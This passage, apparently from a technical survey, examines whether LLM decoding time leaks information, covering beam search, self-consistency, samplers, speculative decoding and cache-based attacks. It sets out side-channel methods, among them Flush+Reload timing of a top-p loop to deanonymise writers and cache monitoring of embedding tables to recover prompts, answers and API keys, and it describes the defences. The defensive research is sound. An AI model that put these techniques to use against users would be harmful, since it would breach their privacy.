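| 100 | 2,286 | 1,275 | 44% |
| 500 | 9,770 | 1,168 | 88% |

The paper's own percentages are larger because they divide the saving by the new count instead of the old one. On a second German-English collection, the saving at width 10 was smaller. A search that waited for *k* finished texts used 260 model calls, one with the exact stopping rule used 252, and best-first search used 230.

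For a text of 20 tokens and a beam width of 5, best-first search needs at least 20 calls, one for each token. It comes close to this minimum when the leading hypothesis stays ahead. If several hypotheses have similar scores, the search keeps switching between them and may need up to about 100 calls. The number of calls therefore reflects how close the scores were. Standard beam search would use about 100 calls in either case.

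In Meister and colleagues' tests, model calls took over 99% of computing time, so fewer calls meant a faster search. This may not hold on a server that runs hypotheses in batches, because standard beam search at width 5 can make its 115 calls in about 23 passes of five hypotheses each, while best-first search picks one hypothesis at a time.

Adaptive pruning keeps the usual order but narrows the beam when some candidates score far below the best. Freitag and Al-Onaizan (2017), in *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation*, tested several thresholds. One drops any candidate that scores more than 2.5 below the best. If scores are natural logarithms of probability, such a candidate is less than about a twelfth as probable as the best. Others apply only to the latest word's score, or limit how many candidates may share the same earlier words.

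For German to English, using all the thresholds together reduced the average number of candidates per step from 4.54 to 3.64 at width 5, making decoding 13% faster, and from 12.19 to 8.44 at width 14, making it 43% faster. Quality did not measurably drop at either width. When Freitag and Al-Onaizan removed the fixed width and relied on the thresholds alone, the average rose to 28 candidates per step and decoding slowed down.

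With this kind of pruning, a step takes more work when many candidates are plausible than when one dominates. But Post and Vilar point out that most decoders fix the beam width when they load the model, because this helps them use graphics processors efficiently. If a server reserves the same space for every step, dropping candidates may save little time, and an observer would then see little variation in running time.

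Running time depends most strongly on the probabilities in exact search, which looks for the single most probable text without limiting the number of hypotheses. It abandons a partial text only when that text's score is no higher than the best finished text's. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared how many forward passes exact search needed for grammar correction, which usually allows few good answers, and for translation, which can allow many. Within 1,000 passes, it had finished nearly all of the grammar corrections but only about half of the translations. Some translations needed around 100,000 passes.

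*Jam or Cream First?* (2022) likewise reports that the running time "varies greatly between language pairs and source sentences", and caps the search at a million partial texts. Exact search is therefore more suitable for research than for a live service.

The number of forward passes in an exact search differs between tasks, but it is only weakly related to how ambiguous a single sentence is. Stahlberg and colleagues measured each sentence's ambiguity by comparing several human-written answers to it. The rank correlation between this measure and the number of forward passes was only 0.18 to 0.20. An observer could probably tell grammar correction from translation by how much computation an exact search takes, but would learn little about how ambiguous a particular sentence was.

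### Drawing answers until they agree

A simpler kind of search, called self-consistency, randomly samples several answers to the same question from the model and returns the most common one. If the program always draws 40 answers, the number of draws carries no information. Many programs save time by stopping once the answers agree, and the number of draws then depends on how the model spreads probability over the possible answers.

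Suppose the program stops as soon as any answer repeats. If answer *i* has probability $p_i$, the chance that the first two draws match is

$$\Pr(\text{stop after two draws}) = \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

The probability that the first two draws match is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for a model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.1 for a model that spreads its probability equally over ten answers. On average, the first model needs 2.2 draws and the second needs 4.7. If each draw is a chain of reasoning that takes ten seconds, the averages differ by about 25 seconds, far more than the fraction of a second in the beam search example. An observer who could tell that the program stopped after two draws would have evidence for the first model, which is about eight times as likely as the second to stop then.

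*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more cautious rule called Adaptive-Consistency. After each draw, the program counts the votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and for the runner-up, $v_2$. It models the leader's true share of the votes between these two with a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$. It stops when the probability that this share is above one half exceeds 0.95.

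If every draw gives the same answer, the probability after *n* draws is $1 - 0.5^{\,n+1}$, which first passes 0.95 at four draws. If one draw gives a different answer, the leading answer needs six votes, so the program makes seven draws.

Aggarwal and colleagues set an upper limit of 40 draws and report averages of 13.8 for mathematics, 15.8 for common-sense questions and 13.1 for symbolic puzzles. Accuracy was at most 0.2 points lower than with all 40 draws. The average varied more between models than between types of question, with 10.0 draws for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21.7 for the weaker Vicuna-13B.

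Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, reduced the number of draws further by alternating between two methods. The model reasons in words for one draw and writes a short program for the next, and the search stops when an answer from one method matches an answer from the other. The methods tend to produce different mistakes, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar chains of reasoning. Across five models and five problem sets, 78.6% of tasks ended after two draws, and the average was 4.3 out of a possible 40. On the same problems, Adaptive-Consistency averaged 7.2 draws, and a rule that stops after a run of identical answers averaged 9.1.

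The average number of draws also rose with the difficulty of the problems, from 2.5 for simple arithmetic word problems to 8.1 for competition mathematics. Someone who could count the draws would therefore learn something about how difficult a question was for the model, though neither paper tests what an outsider could infer.

Counting the chains from the total time alone would be harder, because two chains of 1,000 tokens take about as long as four chains of 500. A server that draws many chains in parallel hides their number almost completely, but it may compute chains it does not need.

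Newer stopping rules use more than vote counts. The rule in *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) also weighs each answer by the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, so the running time depends on the output distribution in a second way. Drawing several answers may be becoming less useful, however. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that when a model solves 98% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt, one draw is enough for most of them. With a strong model and easy questions, nearly every search would stop at the minimum number of draws, so the number would reveal little.

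### What an observer would see

Most chat services sample their answers, so beam search matters mainly elsewhere. Recent research uses it in several fields. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* treats it as an efficient way to get several candidate programs at once. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) uses both frame-by-frame and token-by-token beam search. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses it to estimate how much of its training text a model can reproduce. That search always runs for a fixed number of steps, regardless of the candidates. These examples do not show how many commercial translation or transcription services still use beam search.

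A service that uses beam search usually cannot stream its answer, because the best hypothesis can change until the end. In the example with the cat, "The" was the best text after one step and "A cat" was the best after two, so a server that had already sent "The" would have had to retract it. The server could safely send any opening words that all its hypotheses share, and Freitag and Al-Onaizan observed that most hypotheses share their earlier words. But a server that waits for the final choice sends everything at once, so a network observer can measure only the total time.

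That total depends on both the length of the answer and any extra steps the search took. The observer can only roughly estimate the length from the size of the encrypted reply. For a translation of 25 tokens, an error of three or four tokens would be as large as the difference of three to five steps between two of the stopping rules above. A search that runs to its maximum length, as in Post and Vilar's case, would be much easier to notice.

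No published experiment seems to have demonstrated a leak specific to beam search. *Whisper Leak* reviews earlier attacks involving token lengths, speculative decoding, output token counts and shared caches, but none involving beam search. The translation attack by Zhang and colleagues used response time only as a proxy for token count. The experiments on search algorithms show that the amount of work varies with the candidates' scores, but the claim that an outsider could learn about discarded candidates from this variation is an inference from how the algorithm works.

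## Does the time taken to choose one token depend on the model's probabilities?

Even in random sampling, which doesn't compare candidate texts, the code that chooses each token can do more work for some probability distributions than for others. *De-Anonymizing Text by Fingerprinting Language Generation* (Sun, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an example in Hugging Face Transformers, whose code for top-p sampling contained a loop whose number of iterations depended on the model's confidence. Another program on the same machine could observe that loop to recognise what a user had typed.

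### A loop that counted the unlikely tokens

Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, called the nucleus. The library's code sorted the tokens, added up their probabilities from the top, and set the score of every token outside the nucleus to minus infinity. It set these scores in a loop that ran once for each token removed.

The number of iterations therefore reveals the exact size of the nucleus. GPT-2, the model in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If the nucleus holds 7 tokens, the loop runs 50,250 times, and if it holds 5,257, the loop runs 45,000 times. The loop takes longer when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens, because there are more tokens to remove.

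Sun and colleagues considered a program that suggests the next word while someone types. After each word, the program runs the model on the text so far and samples a suggestion. The size of the nucleus depends on what the user has typed, so the loop leaks information about the user's writing even if the user rejects the suggestion.

### Nucleus sizes as a fingerprint

A single nucleus size reveals little, since countless texts leave a model with 40 plausible next tokens. But a text of 2,700 words produces a series of 2,700 sizes, and two unrelated texts are very unlikely to produce similar series. Sun and colleagues measure how far apart two series *a* and *b* of length *N* are with the ordinary Euclidean distance:

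$$\lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

They call a series a fingerprint if no other text of the same length has a series within a certain distance of it, called the uniqueness radius, $U(N)$. The definition makes an exception for texts that share 50 consecutive words at the same position, because such texts probably have a common source.

To estimate the radius, Sun and colleagues took posts from six Reddit forums and joined each user's posts together. Among 500 sequences of 2,700 words from one forum, the distances clustered around 105,000, or a typical difference of about 2,000 tokens at each position. They fitted a curve to these distances and used it to choose a radius for which the probability of a smaller distance would be $10^{-18}$. For 2,700 words, the radius was about 73,400.

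That probability is an extrapolation, since 500 sequences form only about 125,000 pairs. Sun and colleagues call the uniqueness of the series a conjecture. As evidence for it, they report that the smallest distance stayed about the same when they added more sequences or switched to another forum.

The conjecture covers only series with a standard deviation above 1,450. Depending on the forum, 42% to 78% of sequences met this condition, and the share was higher in forums with shorter posts. The researchers suggest that this is because the model is less certain at the start of a post, where it has little text to go on, so a user who writes many short posts produces more large nuclei.

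### Matching a text to a measurement

The observer records nucleus sizes while the user types, and later tries to match the recording to anonymous texts published online. For each text, the observer runs the same model to compute the true series of nucleus sizes. A text matches if its series is close enough to the recorded one.

The measurement error determines how close is close enough. The observer's program used Flush+Reload, which removes a piece of shared code from the processor's cache and then times how long the code takes to load again. A fast load means another program has used the code in the meantime. Each measurement took around a hundred times as long as one iteration of the loop, so the observer detected only about 1.1% of the iterations and had to multiply the count by about 91.

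Suppose the recording is always within $d(N)$ of the true series for the text the user typed. Any unrelated text's series is at least $U(N)$ from that true series, so it is at least $U(N)-d(N)$ from the recording. Using this difference as the threshold rules out false matches, as long as both bounds hold. Sun and colleagues cautiously set $d(N)$ at ten standard deviations above the average error. For 2,700 words, $d(N)$ was about 41,600, which left a threshold of about 31,900.

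The method needs long texts because the distance between unrelated series grows faster with length than the measurement error does. In a test on Reddit posts, more than 99% of recordings fell within the threshold once the texts reached 1,900 words. The researchers had discarded the noisiest 6% of recordings, and counting those as failures lowers the figure to 93%.

The researchers then tried the attack on two archives, using the small version of GPT-2 and a top-p threshold of 0.9. They simulated each user typing their old posts into the suggestion program while the observer's program ran in a sandbox on the same processor core.

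The first archive came from the forum of Silk Road, an online black market that closed in 2013. It included 41 users with at least 2,700 words of posts. Only 18 had series that varied enough, and the attack matched all of them. Their measurement errors were between 20,900 and 25,600, or roughly 400 to 500 tokens per position, well within the threshold.

The second archive came from a chat channel about the Ubuntu operating system, where messages averaged 9.5 words. The 200 most active users all had series that varied enough. The researchers removed noisy recordings and two users with unusual characters in their names, and the attack matched all but one of the remaining 186 users. Recall was 93.4% when the noisy recordings counted as failures.

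These results depend on conditions that favoured the observer, who had a program on the user's machine, a copy of the model and about 2,700 words from each user. The attack can only recognise a text that the observer already has, so it could link an anonymous post to a computer but could not read a private message. The simulated users also never corrected themselves. Real users delete and rewrite, which adds extra nucleus sizes to the recording and can cause missed matches. However, Sun and colleagues chose a simple matching rule that they could analyse mathematically, and they expect a neural network could handle noisier measurements.

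### The repair

Sun and colleagues proposed a loop that always goes through the whole vocabulary and performs the same operations on each token. It computes a number that is zero if the token is in the nucleus and infinite if it is not, then subtracts this number from the token's score. This leaves the scores of tokens in the nucleus unchanged and sets all others to minus infinity. Because the number of iterations is always the same, an observer learns nothing by counting them.

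The new loop was on average 1.15 times slower. This added about 0.1% to the running time of the sampling function, which takes very little time compared with running the model. When the researchers simulated a user typing 2,700 words, the repaired program was 0.3% faster, so any slowdown was smaller than the machine's normal fluctuations.

Some differences remain after the repair. Some processors take slightly longer to add or multiply certain numbers, and on some an observer can detect which part of a cache line a program has used. Exploiting either would require much more precise measurements than counting the iterations of a loop.

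Code for graphics processors often avoids the original problem without any special effort. *Sorting-Free GPU Kernels for LLM Sampling* (Xing, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a sampler from vLLM that sorts the whole vocabulary, adds up the probabilities and masks the unwanted tokens. Each operation covers the entire list at once, so the amount of work hardly depends on how many tokens the program masks. But sorting more than 100,000 scores for every token is slow, so developers have looked for methods that avoid it. With some of these, the amount of work depends on the probabilities again.

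### Drawing until a token qualifies

Suppose a service uses top-k sampling with *k* set to 50. The program can draw a token from the full distribution, check whether it is among the 50 most probable, and draw again if it is not. This method, called rejection sampling, gives exactly the same odds as finding the top 50 first and drawing from them.

If the top 50 tokens have a combined probability of *M*, the program needs 1/*M* draws on average, just as an answer with a constant stop probability *h* has an average length of 1/*h*. One draw is nearly always enough when the model is confident and *M* is 0.99, but the program needs five on average when *M* is 0.2. Anyone who could count the draws would therefore learn something about how widely the model had spread its probability.

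Top-p sampling reveals much less in this way. Its *M* is the probability of the nucleus, which is at least the threshold *p*. With a threshold of 0.9, the average is at most about 1.11 draws, however uncertain the model is.

FlashInfer, a GPU library used by the serving engines vLLM and SGLang, reduces the number of draws. When it rejects a token, it uses that token's probability as a "pivot" and makes the next draw only from tokens with higher probabilities. To check a token under top-p sampling, it adds up the probabilities of all the more probable tokens. If the total has reached *p*, the token lies outside the nucleus. For top-k sampling, it counts the more probable tokens instead.

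In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a top-p threshold of 0.5 allows only the first token, so plain rejection sampling needs an average of 1/0.6, or 1.67, draws. With a pivot, the program might still draw the third token, then the second, then the first, but it can never draw the same unwanted token twice, and the average falls to 1.43 draws.

A general formula follows from the same reasoning. Rank the tokens from most to least probable. The program draws and rejects an unwanted token *i* only if it comes up before every token ranked above it, which has a probability of $p_i/(p_1+\dots+p_i)$. The average number of draws is therefore

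$$1+\sum_{i\ \text{unwanted}}\frac{p_i}{p_1+\dots+p_i}\ \le\ 1+\ln\frac{1}{M}.$$

| Combined probability of the allowed tokens (*M*) | Average draws, plain rejection | Average draws with a pivot, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.61 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5.61 |

The pivot makes the number of draws much less sensitive to the distribution, but not constant. Xing and colleagues, who develop FlashInfer, found that the program usually needed few rounds, but they could not guarantee a maximum. They warned that sampling time could therefore vary between distributions and make the gaps between tokens uneven. They were concerned that this would make a server less predictable, not that it might leak information.

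In March 2025 they described a version with two pivots, which limits the number of rounds. The program keeps track of a range that must contain the cutoff between allowed and unwanted tokens. At first, this range runs from zero to the highest probability in the vocabulary. Each round then works as follows:

1. The program draws a token from those above the bottom of the range. If the token qualifies, the search ends.
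2. If it does not qualify, the program also tests the point halfway between the token's probability and the top of the range.
3. If the cutoff lies below the halfway point, that point becomes the new top and the token's probability becomes the new bottom. Otherwise, the halfway point becomes the new bottom.

Each unsuccessful round cuts the range by at least half. Thirty such rounds would shrink it by a factor of a billion, and the search cannot continue beyond the precision of the computer's stored numbers. In the example with three tokens, if the program draws the third token first, it then tests the halfway point between 0.1 and 0.6, which is 0.35. The cutoff is higher than that, so the program also excludes the second token without drawing it, and finishes in the next round.

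The limit prevents very long searches, but the number of rounds within it depends on the probabilities and on chance. FlashInfer's documentation still lists multi-round rejection sampling as the default for top-k. A newer option, designed to give the same token whatever else is in the batch, finds the exact cutoff and then draws once.

Batching would make the rounds hard for an observer to count. FlashInfer handles each request in a batch in parallel, and the server must wait for all of them to finish before starting the next forward pass. The delay therefore depends on the slowest request, which may belong to another user.

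The time taken by the draw can also vary. FlashInfer picks a random number between zero and one, then goes through the vocabulary in blocks, adding up probabilities until the total passes that number. With blocks of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256, it may stop after one block or continue through all 32. Tokens near the start of the vocabulary therefore take less time to find. FlashInfer still has to check the draw against the rest of the vocabulary, so only part of the work varies in this way.

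### Searching for the cutoff

Rejection sampling returns only one token, but some applications need the full set of allowed tokens. *Qrita* (Park, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to find this set without sorting. vLLM now uses this method for its default top-k and top-p sampler written in Triton, a language for programming graphics processors.

The program first estimates the average and spread of the scores from a sample, and uses them to set a cutoff that should leave a few hundred candidates. If there are more than *k* candidates, or their combined probability is above *p*, the program searches only among them. Otherwise it searches the full vocabulary.

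To find the exact cutoff, the program divides the range of scores into four equal parts. It counts the tokens above each dividing point, or adds up their probabilities, to find which part contains the cutoff. It then divides that part into four, and so on. The program stops when it finds the cutoff or after 18 iterations, by which point the range is about 69 billion times smaller than at the start.

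The running time depends heavily on whether the rough cut leaves enough tokens. Park and colleagues measured this on an H100, a data-centre processor, with 1,024 distributions over a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A version without some of the later optimisations took 1.3 ms when the rough cut left enough tokens and 5.4 ms when it didn't.

In tests on Wikipedia text with *k* set to 50, the rough cut succeeded every time. With *p* set to 0.9, the success rate ranged from 90% for Qwen3-8B to 100% for Gemma3-4B. The cut fails when the tokens above the rough cutoff hold too little probability, which is more likely when the model spreads its probability widely. A slow step under top-p sampling would therefore be some evidence that the model was uncertain.

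The effect on a single answer would be small. The H100 has 132 multiprocessors, so each one handled about eight distributions in turn, and one failure would add around half a millisecond. In a separate test with a larger Qwen model, Park and colleagues measured a median of 19 to 21 ms per token. A failed rough cut would add about 2 or 3% to that time. A failure in someone else's request could cause the same delay.

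### Drawing with the same work every time

vLLM uses Gumbel-max sampling, which avoids repeated draws by adding Gumbel noise to the scores and picking the token with the highest total. The program can generate each noise value by picking *u* at random between zero and one and computing $-\ln(-\ln u)$.

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. If the random numbers are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the totals are −0.31, 0.30 and −2.20, and the program picks the second token.

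The method performs one addition and one comparison for each token, so the number of operations is the same whether the probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many. Ruiz and colleagues carry it out in a single pass, storing only the highest total so far and its token.

Services differ partly because of this choice. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Hugging Face's library and Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, instead find the token using a running total of probabilities, as FlashInfer's rejection sampler does.

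Gumbel-max sampling makes only the time taken by the draw independent of the model's probabilities. If the operator also wants top-k or top-p filtering, the program must first find the allowed tokens, for example with Qrita's search, and the time this takes can still vary. Ruiz and colleagues switched off both filters in their speed comparisons.

They also measured how long the draw takes compared with the model's last layer, which computes the scores. With their method, the draw took 2.3% of the combined time for a single request and about 6% for batches of 64 or more. With the conventional method of computing all the probabilities and then drawing, the share rose from 6.3% to as much as 28.7%. A faster sampler thus leaves less time that could vary.

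### When the answer must follow a format

Some services require an answer in a fixed format, such as a database query or a data file, so at each step the program must exclude tokens that would break the format's rules. The usual method, token masking, checks every token in the vocabulary before drawing one, which takes about the same amount of work at every step. Developers can prepare many of these checks in advance for common kinds of grammar, but checking over 100,000 tokens can be very slow when the rules are more complicated.

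In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the checks by drawing a token before checking it. If the token breaks a rule, the program discards it and draws another. If the tokens that the rules allow have combined probability *Z*, plain rejection sampling needs 1/*Z* draws on average, just as it needs 1/*M* for top-k sampling.

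The number of draws is closely related to a standard measure of how much the rules change the model's predictions. If $p_0$ is the model's original distribution and $p$ is the distribution after excluding the forbidden tokens, their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

Excluding the forbidden tokens multiplies the probability of every allowed token by 1/*Z*, so the ratio inside the logarithm is always 1/*Z* and the divergence is −ln *Z*. If the allowed tokens together have a probability of 0.9, the divergence is about 0.11 and the program needs 1.1 draws on average. If they together have a probability of 0.01, the divergence is about 4.6 and the program needs 100 draws on average.

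The adaptive version removes each forbidden token after rejecting it, so it never checks the same one twice. A forbidden token *x* is drawn before any allowed token with probability $p_0(x)/(p_0(x)+Z)$. The average number of rejections is the sum of these probabilities over all forbidden tokens.

Suppose the allowed tokens have a combined probability of 0.01 and a single forbidden token has the remaining 0.99. The program almost always draws the forbidden token first, removes it and then draws an allowed one, so it averages about two checks. If the 0.99 is instead split evenly among 99 forbidden tokens, the average is about 50 checks. The divergence is 4.6 in both cases, so even an observer who knew the exact number of checks could not work out the divergence from it.

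After finding a valid token, the full "weighted" method keeps checking tokens until it finds a second. It uses the rejections to estimate *Z*, which indicates whether the text has reached a point where the rules are hard to follow. In tests with text patterns, the method typically checked only two or three tokens per step, and that number rose with the divergence in the hardest cases.

The rejections give the program information about the output distribution. With plain rejection sampling, the number of draws alone is an unbiased estimate of 1/*Z*, so an observer who could count the draws could also estimate 1/*Z*. The adaptive version reveals less, because the program may need only a few checks even when *Z* is very small.

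A check can take much longer than a random draw, since it may involve running a parser or a simulation. Lipkin and colleagues measured average times of 0.79 seconds for a database query without the rules and 1.07 seconds with adaptive rejection sampling. For data files, the averages were 2.37 and 3.78 seconds. Some of the difference may come from changes in the text, and their Python code was relatively unoptimised. Still, these times suggest that constrained sampling could cause much larger delays than an ordinary top-p filter. Lipkin and colleagues did not test what an outsider could learn from the delays.

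### Has anyone exploited the newer samplers?

No published experiment seems to have recovered a text, or information about the output distribution, from the running time of FlashInfer, Qrita or adaptive rejection sampling. The measurements show that the amount of work can depend on the probabilities, but no one has tested whether an observer could separate this effect from everything else that happens during a forward pass. Over a network, ordinary delays would hide differences of microseconds.

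A variable running time need not be dangerous, as work in cryptography shows. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) examined proposed digital signature methods, some of which use rejection sampling. Rejection sampling makes their running time vary, but this is usually harmless because the program does not sample from the secret key directly. It might scramble the key together with a counter and sample from the result. An observer who counts the rejections then learns at most something about scrambled values that the program has thrown away.

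A language model's sampler has no such protection, because it draws directly from the output distribution. The number of rejections is relevant to an observer who wants to learn about that distribution.

Developers of privacy software already treat random sampling as a possible source of leaks. *MammothDP* (2026) describes a system that adds random noise to protect the people in a dataset. Standard noise generators can reveal the noise through their timing or memory use, which would undermine the protection, so the system uses a generator that runs in constant time. Language model decoders could also sample in constant time, and Gumbel-max sampling without filters already comes fairly close.

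### Reading the tokens from the cache

An observer with a program on the same machine may have a much more direct way to learn the text. When a model processes a token, it first looks up a row of numbers in a large table called the embedding table. Each token has its own row, so a program that can detect which row the model has just read can identify the token. Each new token goes back into the model for the next step, so the observer can learn the answer as well as the prompt.

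In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used Flush+Reload to monitor the embedding table on a desktop computer. The observer's program opened the same model file as the victim's software, so the two shared one copy of the table in memory. The attack works only if the ordinary processor handles the embedding table. This is the default in popular software for running models locally, even when a graphics processor does the rest.

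The researchers used timing to help correct false detections and gaps in the cache measurements. In one example, the model produced about 100 tokens per second at regular intervals, so a detection between two expected times was probably false, and a long gap suggested a missing token. The researchers trained a language model to repair the text using both the timing and the words. The reconstructed answers had an average edit distance of 5.2% from the originals, a measure of how many characters would have to change to make them match.

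Prompts were harder to reconstruct, with an average edit distance of 17.3%. The model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so the cache reveals the words but not their order. A second language model then ordered them, using the reconstructed answer as a guide. This worked well for prompts of about 20 tokens, but reconstructions of prompts of about 180 tokens were only about a third similar to the originals by the same character-based measure.

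*Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) describes a similar attack on a server where the observer and the victim share an ordinary processor. Running the model soon pushes rows of the table out of the cache, so an observer who monitors too many tokens misses some. From a single answer, the attack recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text and 80 to 90% of an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. The key was easier to recover because it used a smaller set of tokens.

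Both attacks depend on how the victim has set up the software. The later attack by Weiss and colleagues, which monitors the conversion of token numbers into text, does not need access to a shared copy of the model's data. Its measurements are much less precise, and a single one identified the correct token less than 1% of the time. The researchers therefore sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn a sequence of groups into text. Depending on the set-up, another language model classified 56% to 87% of the reconstructed general chat answers and 78% to 93% of the medical answers as having the same meaning as the originals. The observer first had to send at least 250 prompts to the same running program to learn its cache patterns.

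Physical signals other than timing can reveal tokens. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovers them from the electromagnetic emissions of a processor as it computes next-token scores. The method can identify tokens absent from the observer's training measurements.

All of these attacks recover words, whereas the loop in the old top-p code revealed only how many tokens the model considered plausible. Someone who has a copy of the model and recovers both the prompt and the answer can compute the probabilities by running the model on that text, so timing the sampler would add very little.

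## What does the pace of speculative decoding say about the model's predictions?

In speculative decoding, the number of tokens produced per forward pass of the large model depends on how well a faster program predicts the large model's output. The accuracy of these predictions affects running time far more than the samplers described above do. For example, one model wrote solutions to mathematics problems more than twice as fast as it wrote news summaries.

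### Guessing and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced the method at Google in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) published a version from DeepMind soon afterwards in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. The method works because a forward pass spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so checking several tokens takes barely longer than producing one. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B on a data-centre processor in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*. The large model's pass took 6.84 ms to check a window of 8 tokens and 6.96 ms to check a window of 16.

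Each round has four steps:

1. A cheap draft program proposes *g* tokens in a row, drawing each from its own distribution *q*.
2. The large model processes all the guesses in one forward pass, which gives its distribution *p* at every position.
3. Going from left to right, the server keeps a guessed token *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)).
4. At the first rejection, the server discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement, giving each token a chance proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*). If it keeps every guess, it draws one extra token from *p*.

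A round therefore yields at least one token and at most *g* + 1.

Suppose the large model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the draft gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The draft proposes the first token too often, so the server keeps it only 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the time. It always keeps the other two. The server therefore rejects 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of proposals and always replaces them with the second token, the only one the draft proposes too rarely. The final probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as the large model's. An observer therefore cannot tell from the text of the answer whether the server used speculative decoding, but may be able to tell from its timing.

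The acceptance rate follows from the rule in step 3. The draft proposes *x* with probability *q*(*x*), and the server keeps it with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). The product is the smaller of *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*), and adding this up over the vocabulary gives

$$a=\sum_x \min\big(p(x),q(x)\big)=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

The quantity after the minus sign is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. In the example it is 0.2, so the acceptance rate is 0.8.

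### From acceptance rate to pace

A guess counts only if the server has kept every guess before it. If each guess survives with the same probability *a*, whatever happened to the others, the first *i* guesses all survive with probability $a^i$. The average number of tokens per round is then

$$1+a+a^2+\dots+a^g=\frac{1-a^{g+1}}{1-a}.$$

Suppose the draft model makes four guesses per round at 2.5 ms each, and the large model takes 50 ms to check them, so a round takes 60 ms. With an acceptance rate of 0.9, a round yields 4.1 tokens on average, or one every 15 ms. With a rate of 0.5, it yields 1.9 tokens, or one every 31 ms. Without speculative decoding, each token would take 50 ms in both cases.

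An observer who could count the tokens in each round could quickly tell these two rates apart. Ten rounds take 0.6 seconds and yield about 41 tokens at the higher rate and 19 at the lower, and the best guess would be right about 99% of the time. In the earlier example, a twofold difference in average answer length let an observer guess correctly only 63% of the time, because an answer provides only one length to measure, compared with many rounds.

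Leviathan and colleagues call the independence assumption a simplification, and real acceptance rates vary within a text. If half the rounds have a rate of 0.9 and half have 0.5, the average is 3.0 tokens per round, whereas a constant rate of 0.7 would give 2.8. The rate can also change within a round. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid decline at later guesses when the draft program makes all of them at once, but *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) reports a slight rise with a small draft model that guesses one token after another. The formula is a reasonable guide to the average pace, but an observer could not use it to calculate an exact acceptance rate.

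### Agreement and certainty

The acceptance rate measures how much the two models' distributions overlap, not how certain the large model is. Suppose both models spread their probability evenly over the same 1,000 tokens. The large model is very uncertain, yet the server keeps every guess and the text appears at full speed. Now suppose the large model gives 99% to one token and the draft model gives 99% to another, with each giving the remaining 1% to the other's top token. The server keeps only 2% of the guesses, even though the large model is nearly certain of the next token.

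But this depends on how the system chooses and checks its guesses. Many draft programs always propose their most probable token. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the large model still samples, the chance of keeping a guess is the probability that the large model gives it. The table compares four arrangements. In the "nearly flat" case, both models spread their probability almost evenly over the same 1,000 tokens, and both give the same token a slightly higher probability than the rest.

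| Draft and large model | Chance of keeping a guess | Nearly flat, shared | Certain, but of different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sample, with the rule above | Sum of min(*p*, *q*) | About 100% | 2% |
| Draft proposes its favourite, large model samples | *p* of that token | About 0.1% | 1% |
| Both choose their favourite | 100% if the favourites match, otherwise 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Both sample separately, and the tokens must match | Sum of *p* × *q* | About 0.1% | 2% |

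Zhou and colleagues found the last rule in the published code for Domino, a recent method. When the two distributions are the same, this rule gives the probability that two independent draws match, which also determined how soon self-consistency could stop.

A fast pace is evidence of the large model's certainty only under the second and fourth rules. Under the second, long runs of accepted guesses mean the large model gave those tokens high probabilities. A slow pace is ambiguous under all four, because the large model may be uncertain or the draft may be wrong.

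### Where the guesses come from

Leviathan and colleagues mostly used a separate, smaller model as the draft, and found that one about a hundred times smaller than the large model usually worked best. They made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times faster this way. Chen and colleagues made Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, 2 to 2.5 times faster.

Many newer systems add a small predictor to the large model. Medusa attaches extra heads that use the large model's internal results to predict tokens further ahead, while EAGLE feeds the same kind of data to a small draft model. Multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek used in its V3 model, trains such a module together with the large model. Because these predictors use what the large model has already computed, they can match its distribution more closely than an unrelated small model can.

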